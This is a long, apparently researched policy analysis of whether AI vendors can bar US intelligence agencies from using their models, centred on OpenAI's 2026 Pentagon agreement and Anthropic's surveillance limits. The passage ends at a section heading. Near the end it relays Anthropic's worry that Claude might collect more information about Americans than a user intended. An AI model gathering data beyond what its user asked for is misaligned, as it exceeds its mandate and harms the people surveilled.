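# Restricting AI use by the line between military and intelligence authorities

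## Military and intelligence authorities in US law and in the Defense Department

The US Department of Defense runs the country's armed forces and houses nine of the 18 organizations in the US intelligence community, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. Some companies that sell AI models to the department are willing to supply soldiers and commanders but not the intelligence agencies, and have tried to write that preference into their terms.

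In the best-known case, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed at the end of February 2026 to supply models for the Defense Department's classified systems. On March 2 it added a statement excluding some of the department's own agencies. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the secondary title a presidential order gave the department in September 2025, the department had affirmed that "Department of War intelligence agencies like the NSA" would need a new agreement to use the models.

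An intelligence exclusion lets the Defense Department use an AI model but bars the department's intelligence agencies from using it. It can work only if US law and the department's organization draw a line between military and intelligence work. People who debate the question often assume that they do, and they name the two sides after parts of federal law, with Title 10 for the military and Title 50 for intelligence. For example, Nolan's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher relayed an assurance from the company's head of national security partnerships that the contract did not cover Title 50 work by the intelligence community.

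### Title 10, Title 50 and the meaning of "authority"

The US Code arranges permanent federal statutes into titles by subject. Title 10, "Armed Forces", organizes the Defense Department. It provides for the Secretary of Defense, the military services and the combatant commands. The combatant commands are joint headquarters that run operations for a region or a function, such as Central Command for the Middle East and Cyber Command for computer networks. Title 50, "War and National Defense", holds most intelligence statutes, above all the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA).

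When officials describe a unit as acting "under Title 10 authority," they are referring to who may order an act, which rules apply to the people who carry it out, whose money pays for it, and which congressional committees hear about it.

Suppose the United States wants to destroy a missile launcher abroad. Under Section 162 of Title 10, the order to strike passes from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander. The law of armed conflict and the commander's rules of engagement apply. The department's ordinary appropriations pay for the missile, and the armed services committees of the House and Senate oversee the operation. Now suppose that NSA analysts found the launcher by listening to its crew's telephone calls. They worked from a list of intelligence requirements, under a presidential intelligence order and procedures that the Attorney General approved. The money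 probably came from a separate intelligence budget, and the intelligence committees oversee the work. People use "Title 10" for activities like the strike and "Title 50" for activities like the intercept. The labels are convenient because each kind of activity tends to have its own orders, rules, money and committees.

Title 10 and Title 50 are still only labels, and each contains both military and intelligence law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on national and defense intelligence lists as relevant law a chapter of Title 10 on the Defense Department's intelligence matters and a chapter of Title 50 on national security. Title 50 also contains a good deal of law unrelated to spying, including the War Powers Resolution, which restricts the President's power to send troops into hostilities, and the law on draft registration. The National Security Act both created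 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and put the armed services under a Secretary of Defense.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency can draw on both Title 10 and Title 50 for the same kind of work. The Department of Defense's main rulebook for intelligence is a September 2024 directive, *DoD Intelligence and Intelligence-Related Activities and Defense Intelligence Component Assistance* (2024). It exempts certain mapping, navigation-safety and disaster-relief work by the agency, and cites a section of Title 10 or, alternatively, a section of Title 50 as the legal basis for that work. A vendor that barred "Title 50 activities" would have to decide whether the ban covered work such as making nautical charts.

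A more common mistake is to read Title 50 as the law of the CIA, or of covert action. Nolan describes the title as the one that "generally governs covert intelligence gathering and covert action", which reflects how people use the phrase but is a poor guide to the law. Covert action legally means activity to influence conditions abroad while the US government keeps its own role unacknowledged, with some statutory exceptions. Secretly collecting information is a separate activity, usually called "clandestine". Most intelligence work is neither covert nor clandestine, and is done by people at desks who translate, compare, count and write.

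The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence community, are the community's only two members outside a cabinet department. Half of the community belongs to the Defense Department, and the 2024 directive lists implementing Title 50 as one of its purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on intelligence support to military operations includes the CIA among the outside agencies that support military activities.

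If "Title 50" meant covert action, a contract clause excluding it would barely restrict the Defense Department. But the term is broader, so the clause would also rule out summarizing intercepted calls, counting aircraft in a satellite image and forecasting another navy's shipbuilding. It would exclude much of the reading and sorting that organizations buy language models to do.

### Nine elements and a wider category

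A vendor could avoid the titles altogether and exclude organizations by name. Here the statute helps, since Section 3003(4) of Title 50 defines the intelligence community by listing its members, or elements. Nine of the 18 belong to the Defense Department. Four of them are agencies in their own right, and the Congressional Research Service describes their work as follows:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) produces intelligence on foreign militaries and manages its production for the Secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the combatant commands.
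- The NSA specializes in cryptology, which takes in signals intelligence and the protection of information, and it has responsibility for computer network operations in support of national security.
- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces intelligence from imagery and mapping.
- The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates the satellites that collect imagery and signals for the others.

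The remaining five are the intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. Coast Guard intelligence normally belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and joins the defense side only when the Coast Guard operates as part of the Defense Department.

An exclusion tied to this list would cover a definite set of organizations. OpenAI's public wording, "agencies like the NSA", is less precise. It most naturally covers the DIA, NGA and NRO as well as the NSA, since people usually mean those four when they refer to the department's intelligence agencies. It is unclear whether the wording also covers Army Intelligence, which is part of a military service.

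The larger difficulty is that much intelligence work happens outside the department's nine intelligence community elements. The Congressional Research Service's list of joint intelligence organizations in the department includes the intelligence directorates of the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and joint force commands, as well as the joint intelligence operations centers. None of these is an element in its own right. Yet an analyst in Central Command's intelligence directorate may read the same reports as a DIA analyst and write something very similar about them.

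The department therefore uses a wider category in its own rules, the defense intelligence component. The directive refers to a 2016 manual for the definition, which covers the standing agencies and also other staffs when they carry out intelligence activities. The directive also refers to a component that is "an intelligence element of a Combatant Command". Its rules apply to intelligence activities even when the organization carrying them out "is not an intelligence unit or intelligence-funded". The Department of War's official register of directives, *DoW Issuances*, lists the 2024 text as in force without amendment.

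Under the directive, however, only defense intelligence components may conduct intelligence activities, unless the Secretary, the under secretary for intelligence or the head of a component specifically authorizes others to do so. Such authorizations can be broad. In a separate directive on human intelligence (information from human sources), the Department of Defense records that the Secretary has authorized the combatant commands and the military departments to conduct it, alongside the DIA.

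This wider category may explain why the contract language OpenAI published mentions "intelligence activities" even though the department's intelligence agencies cannot use the model. The sentence requires any handling of private information in those activities to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other law. It could plausibly apply to the intelligence directorate of a combatant command. Another possible explanation is that the sentence came first and the exclusion a few days later, so nobody had to reconcile them. Either way, barring the agencies does not by itself bar intelligence work.

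The category's outer boundary is also unclear. The directive has a further class of "intelligence-related activities", and the department presumes, unless shown otherwise, that a project belongs in it if the project spends intelligence money but does not fall under the presidential order on intelligence. Using methods or technology similar to those of intelligence does not necessarily put a project in this class. The directive's examples of work outside it include force protection, monitoring of the department's own forces, sensors so closely tied to a weapon that they mainly supply immediate targeting data, and "cyberspace surveillance and reconnaissance operations", so not all surveillance counts as intelligence. The lawyers who advise each part of the department decide whether a proposed activity has an intelligence-related purpose, and the department's General Counsel has the final word.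 Because the test depends on purpose, two analysts could give the same model nearly identical tasks and only one of the tasks would count as intelligence-related.

A vendor might not know that it is dealing with a defense intelligence component. The directive permits these components to contract with companies inside the United States without identifying themselves if the purchase is routine or a senior official has approved the concealment in writing. Its examples of routine purchases include car rentals, office space and commercial information technology. A frontier AI model under a negotiated contract resembles none of these examples and would be hard to count as routine, though a few ordinary subscriptions might more plausibly qualify. Universities have firmer protection, because a component must tell an American academic institution about its affiliation before signing a contract with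 it for goods or services.

"The intelligence agencies" could therefore mean four agencies, nine elements, or every staff that does intelligence work. If a vendor restricted only the four agencies, the service intelligence arms and the commands' analysts could still use its model. A restriction based on the broadest meaning would cut off the intelligence directorate of every combatant command. Commanders plan operations using intelligence from those directorates, so the department seems unlikely to buy a model for military planning on those terms.

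### The Secretary of Defense in both chains

The Secretary of Defense oversees both the department's military users and its intelligence users, whichever group a vendor excludes. Section 113 of Title 10 gives the Secretary authority, direction and control over the whole department, and the military chain of command runs through the Secretary to the combatant commanders. The Secretary's intelligence duties come largely from Title 50. Section 3038 of Title 50 makes the Secretary responsible, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, for ensuring that the department's elements carry out their national tasks. It specifically requires the Secretary to maintain a unified signals intelligence organization through the NSA. The NSA is thus both a Title 50 agency, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, and an agency under a Title 10 official. The Congressional Research Service also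 lists it, with the DIA and NGA, among the department's combat support agencies.

The Director of National Intelligence is the President's principal adviser on intelligence and has real power over priorities and budgets, but does not command the NSA in the way that a general commands a division. Day to day, the two lines meet in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security. The under secretary acts for the Secretary in exercising "authority, direction, and control" over intelligence policy, organization and support to warfighters, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) puts it. The same person holds a second post as Director of Defense Intelligence and in that capacity reports to the Director of National Intelligence. (This is not the arrangement usually known as the dual hat, by which one officer leads both Cyber Command and the NSA.)

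The Congressional Research Service concludes in its 2026 primer that national and defense intelligence "are not discrete enterprises". The NSA does both. The primer distinguishes them by customer and level. National intelligence serves the strategic needs of the President, the cabinet and other policymakers. Defense intelligence also covers strategic needs, but extends down to those of a commander who wants to know what is behind the next hill.

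Because of the Secretary's double role, a contract that bars only the intelligence agencies from using a vendor's software does not prevent its use for intelligence work. The Secretary can lawfully assign an intelligence task to a command or a service, which can then use the software it already has without breaching the contract. Whether or not any Secretary has done this or wants to, the vendor would be relying on an organization chart that the customer largely controls.

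### Two intelligence budgets

Funding at first appears to provide a firmer boundary. Congress funds intelligence through two programs. The National Intelligence Program, managed by the Director of National Intelligence, pays for strategic work across the intelligence community. The Military Intelligence Program, managed by the under secretary, pays for intelligence that supports tactical military needs. Under the working rule in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on intelligence budgets, a program is mainly national if it supports more than one department or several intelligence elements, as satellite imagery does, and mainly military if it meets a need unique to the Defense Department.

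The government publishes only the total budgets for the national and military intelligence programs. Congress appropriated $73.3 billion to the national program for fiscal year 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The military program received $27.8 billion that year, as Edwards reported in *DOD Reveals $27.8B FY25 Topline Budget for Military Intelligence Program* (2025). Its fiscal 2026 budget is $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026), less than the $33.6 billion the administration had requested.

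ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) lists a request of $81.9 billion, the same as the year before. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* lists $50.0 billion, about 50 percent more than the previous request.

| Fiscal year | National Intelligence Program | Military Intelligence Program |
|---|---|---|
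| 2024, appropriated | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion |
| 2025, appropriated | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion |
| 2026, requested | $81.9 billion | $33.6 billion |
| 2027, requested | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion |

The larger budget fully funds the CIA and ODNI, but a substantial part of it goes to strategic programs at the NSA, NGA, DIA and NRO. All nine defense elements also receive money from the military program. The amount the NSA gets from each budget is classified.

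Some of the separation has legal force. The intelligence committees set spending levels through a classified schedule that has the status of law, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal 2026 confirms. Officials may move money out of the national program only as the National Security Act allows, a limit that *Senate Report 119-51* restates. Congress also receives separate justification books for the two programs, and those for the national program go to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

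The military and national intelligence budgets overlap in places. By statute, the Director of National Intelligence helps develop the military program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)*. The Defense Department may spend military program money to expand or sustain systems that belong to the national program, and some shared projects have used money from both. In May 2025, the general then performing the duties of NSA director was one of three witnesses who defended the military program before a House Armed Services subcommittee, as Olay reported in *Senior Officials Say Military Intel Budget Request Aligns With DOD Priorities* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a single bill with nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence community together.

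A vendor could write an exclusion based on funding and refuse any order paid for with intelligence money. This would be easier to audit than an exclusion based on purpose. But the funding source shows only who paid for a system, and several organizations may use it afterwards. The exclusion would also miss intelligence work by units without intelligence funding, and the department's directive expressly provides for such work.

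### What Executive Order 12333 and FISA govern

The rules on what intelligence agencies may collect come mainly from two instruments, both named in the contract language that OpenAI published. One is Executive Order 12333, the basic charter for intelligence work, which President Reagan signed in December 1981 and later presidents amended. It assigns duties to each element of the intelligence community, including those in the Defense Department. An element may collect, keep or share information about "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and certain American organizations) only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The Defense Department's procedures are in the 2016 manual that also defines the defense intelligence component, and the 2024 directive adds that collection about US persons must use the "least intrusive means feasible". A President can change the order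 without Congress.

FISA is a statute, so only Congress can change it. It mainly governs electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence purposes. In the standard case, the government must show a special court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which lets the government compel American communications companies to help it surveil foreigners abroad. The court approves the program's general procedures but not each target.

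Much of what the NSA collects overseas falls outside FISA and under the executive order alone, and critics of OpenAI's agreement saw a gap there. When the agency intercepts a foreigner's call, an American may be at the other end, and the agency then holds an American's words without having targeted anyone in the United States. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argued on this ground that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance", in a post that Nolan quotes. The order does permit this kind of collection, but whether to call it domestic surveillance is partly a dispute about words. The interception happens abroad and the American is not its target, although the government may end up holding the same conversation either way.

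FISA and the executive order can both apply to military organizations as well as intelligence agencies. FISA makes it a crime for anyone acting under color of law, including military personnel, to conduct electronic surveillance that no statute authorizes, so a combatant command cannot justify tapping telephones in Ohio by describing the work as military. The executive order is addressed chiefly to the intelligence community, but the department's directive applies it to intelligence activities by any part of the department. An Army logistics office specially authorized to do intelligence work would have to follow the same rules on Americans' information as the NSA, even though an exclusion aimed at "agencies like the NSA" would not affect the office's access to the model.

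## The case for excluding intelligence agencies by contract

An exclusion that names agencies leaves much intelligence work unrestricted, but a vendor may have good reasons to want one. OpenAI settled on its version during a few days of public criticism in early 2026, and its executives described it in three different ways.

### How OpenAI came to exclude the agencies

OpenAI was already a Defense Department supplier under a June 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools for warfighting and office work. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, lists the deal as an "other transaction", a type of agreement exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic, Google and xAI signed similar agreements that summer.

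In early 2026 the department sought to extend these deals to its classified networks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The talks collapsed, and the administration moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge overturned that designation in August.

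OpenAI signed its own classified-network agreement on Friday, February 27, and published several of the clauses the next day. Critics focused on the clause that lets the department use the models "for all lawful purposes", since intelligence agencies can lawfully collect a great deal of information about Americans. The first version of the exclusion was a response to this criticism. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, assured the researcher Noam Brown that the contract did not cover Title 50 work. Brown repeated this on social media, where Nolan found it. OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment.

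On Monday, March 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additions to the agreement and conceded that the company had rushed the original. Axios reported that Altman had approached Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, to rework the terms. Two new clauses prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. Lawyers soon disputed what "intentionally" and "surveillance" leave out. Altman also gave the second version of the exclusion, saying the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "for example, the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services. Axios's sources said the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it.

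A third version was in print by the next morning. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported that Mulligan said the agreement barred "Defense Intelligence Components", the department's term for its widest category of intelligence organizations, which includes the NSA, the NGA and the DIA. Mulligan also wrote on Tuesday that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. On that account, OpenAI was postponing work with the NSA and did not object to it in principle.

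No agreement between OpenAI and the NSA appears to have become public by December 2026, nor does any later amendment that restates or drops the exclusion. The HigherGov award record last changed on March 31, which would fit a formal signing of the March additions. But it also shows that the department extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its listed value by one dollar, so routine paperwork could equally explain the change.

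On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to put AI on classified networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some were already on contract while others were still settling details. OpenAI may have been in the first group, since it had a deal from February. It is unclear whether the announcement changed any terms of that deal.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not name any companies, and access can range from a subscription to a copy of the model on a government network.

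An intelligence agency may also use a model to test it. A presidential order of June 2026 tells the NSA to assess how well AI models can hack, and invites developers to hand over their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers can decline to hand a model over, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's classified assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). NSA staff could therefore run OpenAI's newest model under the order without any change to the contract for military use. It is unclear whether OpenAI would count this as a service to the agency.

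### What an exclusion by agency can achieve

A vendor can tell who is using a model more easily than why. If a contract bans an activity, the vendor has to find out what an analyst means to do with a list of telephone locations, and the analyst's own lawyers may disagree about how to classify it. If the contract bans the NSA, the vendor has to find out only whether the user is part of the agency, which has its own buyers, networks and employees. The rule is also easy for the customer to follow, since an administrator can turn down the NSA's request for an account without a legal opinion.

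The ban also removes the NSA, which managed surveillance programs that past administrations considered lawful. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) lists several that ran under Executive Order 12333 and gathered data on millions of people, as well as the nationwide collection of Americans' phone records, which went on for a decade under a provision of FISA. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

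A contract that permits every lawful use gives no protection against a program of this kind while government lawyers approve of it. Probably the best argument for an agency exclusion is that it keeps the model out of the program regardless of what the lawyers think or whether the program meets anyone's definition of surveillance. The clauses added on March 2 depend on contested words, which a ban on the NSA mostly avoids.

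The exclusion also means that someone at OpenAI must sign new terms before the NSA can use a model, which gives employees a specific decision to object to. Under an agreement open to the whole department, the NSA could start using one through an internal arrangement that OpenAI's leaders never hear about. Brown wanted to go further. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* describes posts in which Brown argued that democratic processes should close the gaps in the law before intelligence agencies get access, so that the public need not rely on trust in AI companies or the agencies. An exclusion could allow time for that, but it wouldn't make Congress act.

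Anthropic's dealings with the NSA suggest that outsiders might see little of such a decision. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. By late April the NSA had access to it, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), although the Defense Department was then in open conflict with the company. Defense One, drawing on New York Times reporting, later described "carveouts" for the NSA, which was testing the model on the defenses of US military networks and testing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

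Someone at Anthropic evidently had to agree to this, but the public learned what the agency was doing with the model from current and former officials who talked to a newspaper. Requiring a separate agreement therefore means the company must make a decision, but it lets the company and the agency choose whether to tell anyone else.

Laperruque calls the exclusion a "meaningful" restriction, citing the intelligence community's powers under FISA, its heavy use of purchased data and the NSA's record. Laperruque also asks whether OpenAI means it as a lasting policy or a temporary division of access. Mulligan's remark about wanting to work with the NSA suggests it is temporary. Either way, the agreement is due to end in June 2027, and OpenAI will then have to decide on the exclusion again.

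Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, was less enthusiastic. A ban on Title 50 activities "reduces the scope" of what the department can do with the system, Jain told Nolan, "but that doesn't solve the problem." Jain meant the problem of commercially available information, which is data anyone can buy, such as phone location records. The government can buy such data on Americans in bulk and analyze it with AI. In Jain's view, this may amount to mass surveillance even though no law forbids it.

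The two views are compatible, and one of Laperruque's examples supports Jain's. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. It is a combatant command, so a ban on "agencies like the NSA" would not cover it. If only one in a hundred of the app's users was American, as Laperruque supposes for the sake of argument, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans. The exclusion would apply to the agencies with the greatest powers to collect data, but anyone with the money could still buy it.

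### Whether the promise is in the contract

This argument assumes that OpenAI's exclusion binds the department, but the published text gives little support for that. OpenAI quotes two clauses under the words "The new language reads", and neither mentions an agency. The promise about the NSA appears in the paragraph above them, where OpenAI says in its own words that the department "also affirmed" it.

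News reports tended not to make the distinction. Kaur's Reuters report, *OpenAI amending deal with Pentagon, CEO Altman says*, presents the affirmation as one of the additions to the deal. It may be one, but every published account of it traces back to OpenAI and its executives. A Pentagon official discussed the new surveillance language with Axios, but Axios attributes the promise about the NSA to Altman alone.

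OpenAI wrote on its web page that the intelligence agencies would need "a new agreement", but Altman wrote in his post that they would need "a follow-on modification to our contract". A modification is easier to make, because the same parties amend a contract they already have. They had been amending this one often enough that a draft or final version numbered P00003 existed by early February 2026.

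The clauses that OpenAI published seem to allow the NSA to use its system. The main one gives "the Department of War" the right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and the NSA is part of that department. Another regulates "intelligence activities" and cites Executive Order 12333 and FISA, which govern most of the NSA's collection. According to The Intercept, the department's underlying prototype agreements with all four companies also named intelligence analysis among the problems that the models should help to solve. The unpublished text may, however, define "the Department of War" to exclude the intelligence agencies.

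The affirmation could be a clause that OpenAI chose not to quote, a letter, or something an official said in a meeting. The difference matters because, as a general rule of US procurement law, only officials with contracting authority can bind the government, and a spoken assurance from anyone else gives a company little to enforce. OpenAI points out that it could terminate the contract if the government violated its terms, but use by the NSA would not violate the contract if the exclusion is not one of those terms.

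Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, though he said so "reluctantly." He doubted that the Pentagon would have accepted a ban on the NSA and the NGA, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence analysis for the war against Iran, then a few days old. Carson co-founded Public First, a super PAC partly funded by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival in the affair.

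The argument has some force, but Carson had not seen the contract either, so it rests on an inference about what the department would want. The department may also have had less to lose than Carson supposed, because it had other models. Central Command was using Anthropic's for tasks such as target identification in the Iran campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Intercept cites, and the NSA had Mythos by April. Officials who expected to get AI for the intelligence agencies elsewhere could have agreed to exclude those agencies from OpenAI's contract without giving up much.

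Alan Rozenshtein, a former attorney in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that if OpenAI had agreed with the government to keep its tools from the NSA, the contract would say so, and a tweet was not enough. He thought OpenAI might either know that its limits were empty and have written the contract for public relations, or understand the contract differently from the government. Only publishing the contract would clear this up, he said. Mulligan had told a critic that week that she did not feel obligated to share its language.

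Part of the contract became public in September 2026, when The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract papers that it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They include an amended OpenAI agreement for classified networks, dated February 27. Neither of The Intercept's articles about the papers mentions a term that excludes intelligence agencies.

This is weak evidence that no such term exists, because the document is three days older than the promise about the NSA. It is more relevant to what Mulligan told Brown, since that assurance concerned the contract as first signed. If the February agreement excluded Title 50 work, the limit should be in the February document, though it could be behind the redactions. The government blacked out a whole section headed "System Oversight", which has no counterpart in the papers released for Google and xAI. The Intercept's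 *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that it also blacked out the text on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models".

One readable passage covers the engineers OpenAI will place with the military. They may go to "warfighting support settings", such as combatant commands, service components and theater components. None of these examples is an intelligence agency, which would be consistent with an exclusion. But the list is expressly incomplete, and a combatant command has its own intelligence staff.

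The status of the released papers is also in dispute. Version P00003 describes models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom turn down a request. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was one. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Some days after that, the lawyer told them that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and the department removed it. Yet a separate paper signed by both sides on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of a version with that number. If the government's own lawyers could not readily say which text was in force, the released papers cannot establish whether an unseen clause exists.

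In its statement to The Intercept about the papers, OpenAI said its signed agreement reflects bans on mass domestic surveillance, on directing autonomous weapons and on high-stakes automated decisions. It did not mention the intelligence agencies. A spokesperson answering questions about red lines had no particular reason to mention them, but the statement was a good opportunity to confirm in writing that the contract excludes them.

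Someone at the department probably gave OpenAI the assurance. Altman announced it publicly while the department was closely following what he said, and no official appears to have contradicted it. OpenAI has not proven that the assurance is an enforceable term, though it could do so by publishing one sentence of the contract.

### Who the exclusion would bar

The three descriptions that OpenAI's executives gave in March would bar different people. Suppose five people in the department each want the model to summarize a batch of intercepted messages about a foreign missile unit. Four will use the summary to write intelligence reports, and the fifth, an operator at Cyber Command, will use it to plan an attack on the unit's computers. The table shows whom the exclusion would bar if it were defined by named agencies, the statutory list of intelligence community elements, or Title 50 authority.

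| User | Named agencies | Intelligence community elements | Title 50 authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA analyst | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| DIA analyst | Barred, if the DIA is "like the NSA" | Barred | Depends on whom the report is for |
| Army intelligence unit | Not barred | Barred, if the unit belongs to the Army's intelligence element | Depends on the task and the orders |
| Central Command intelligence staff | Not barred | Not barred | Probably not barred, but open to argument |
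| Cyber Command operator | Not barred | Not barred | Not barred while the operation is a military one |

The NSA analyst is the only one of the five excluded in every column. The Army unit is hard to classify because the statute lists the Army's intelligence elements without specifying how far down the Army they extend. A large intelligence command plainly counts, but an intelligence officer with two assistants in an infantry battalion arguably does not. The exclusion does not apply to the Cyber Command operator in any column, and the command has had its own small OpenAI agreement since October 2025, according to HigherGov.

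Commentators disagree about how to classify the DIA. Laperruque and Mulligan count it among the excluded agencies. Nolan, writing the day before Mulligan's list appeared, treated it as mainly a Title 10 agency with some Title 50 work, and warned that a ban on Title 50 work would not automatically stop it from running AI over commercial data. These writers are mostly applying different tests. The DIA is an intelligence agency by name and belongs to the intelligence community, but its support to military operations is commonly labeled Title 10. Under a test based on authority, the analyst in the example might be free to summarize the messages for a commander at Central Command but barred from doing so for the White House.

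The DIA has bought phone location data that included Americans and searched it without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval, according to The Intercept, which cites reporting from 2021. A vendor's exclusion that doesn't cover the DIA would therefore miss one of the clearest known cases of what critics fear.

If Mulligan used "Defense Intelligence Components" in the department's sense, the exclusion would be broader than in any column of the table. It would bar both the Army unit and Central Command's intelligence staff, since both do intelligence work. But the published contract regulates intelligence activities, and under this reading almost nobody could use the model for them. Mulligan may have used the term loosely, since the agencies she listed are all large standing ones. The named-agency reading fits the published text best, because it leaves some users for the contract's intelligence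 clause to regulate and matches the words "agencies like the NSA".

That reading is also the easiest for OpenAI to check, and it leaves at least three of the five people in the table with access to the model. Under the Title 50 reading, which sounds more thorough, the department's lawyers would decide task by task what is excluded.

None of the readings deals with people who are employed by one organization and assigned to another. Laperruque asks how accessible the model will be in a joint task force that includes staff from the intelligence agencies. A DIA analyst on assignment to Central Command, for example, might work beside colleagues who use the model. The analyst may not use it if the exclusion depends on who employs them, but may if it depends on which organization runs the office.

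It is also unclear which products the promise covers. Altman promised that the intelligence agencies would not use "our services". In February 2026 OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), the platform's users are 3 million civilian and military personnel, roughly the department's entire workforce. The department approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on August 31 (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). If "our services" means every OpenAI product, somebody has to keep those agencies' employees from using ChatGPT on a platform built for the whole department. If it means only the classified deployment, an NSA analyst could use ChatGPT there for unclassified work without breaking the promise.

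## Two rival views: restrict activities, or leave the limits to the law

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, let the Defense Department's intelligence analysts use its models. Its terms barred everyone in the department from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department objected to these limits too. It wanted vendors to permit any lawful use and leave the restrictions to Congress, the courts and its own lawyers. Neither position depends on the line between Title 10 and Title 50, though each has its own problems.

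### Anthropic's limits on activities

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on February 26, 2026, the day before its talks with the Department of War collapsed. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" and listed intelligence analysis among the department's existing uses of Claude, but he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values."

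Anthropic had been selling to intelligence agencies since 2024. That June, its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions to the company's usual terms for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as exposing covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic later built a version called Claude Gov specifically for the intelligence community, according to a company representative cited in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*.

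Anthropic loosened its terms for the department over time. In 2024 it banned weapons design and malicious cyber operations for government customers. By January 2026 it allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Throughout, it kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

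Anthropic's published *Usage Policy* for ordinary customers follows the same principle. It "focuses on how our products and services are used" and does not rule out whole industries. It prohibits tracking people without their consent by monitoring their movements, communications or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data". The policy is much stricter than the department's terms were, and would even prohibit battlefield management. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with a government customer if it considers those restrictions and the accompanying safeguards adequate.

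A limit on activities does not require anyone to decide whether a user is acting under Title 10 or Title 50. Under Anthropic's terms, an NSA analyst and a Central Command analyst could both use Claude to summarize intercepted messages about a foreign missile unit, but neither could use it to profile everyone who attended a demonstration in Chicago. The Secretary of Defense could not get around the ban by giving the job to a different command, as he could with a ban on named agencies. The ban should also apply to US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a prayer app.

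But it draws a new line between foreign intelligence and domestic surveillance. If an NSA analyst searches for an American's name in messages intercepted abroad, Anthropic and the department might disagree about which side of the line the search falls on. They might also disagree about how many Americans' records an analyst can examine before the surveillance becomes "mass".

Anthropic's worry was technical as well as moral. According to the court, Amodei told the department that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". If so, even a careful analyst could exceed the limits by accident.

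### The wording of OpenAI's surveillance clause

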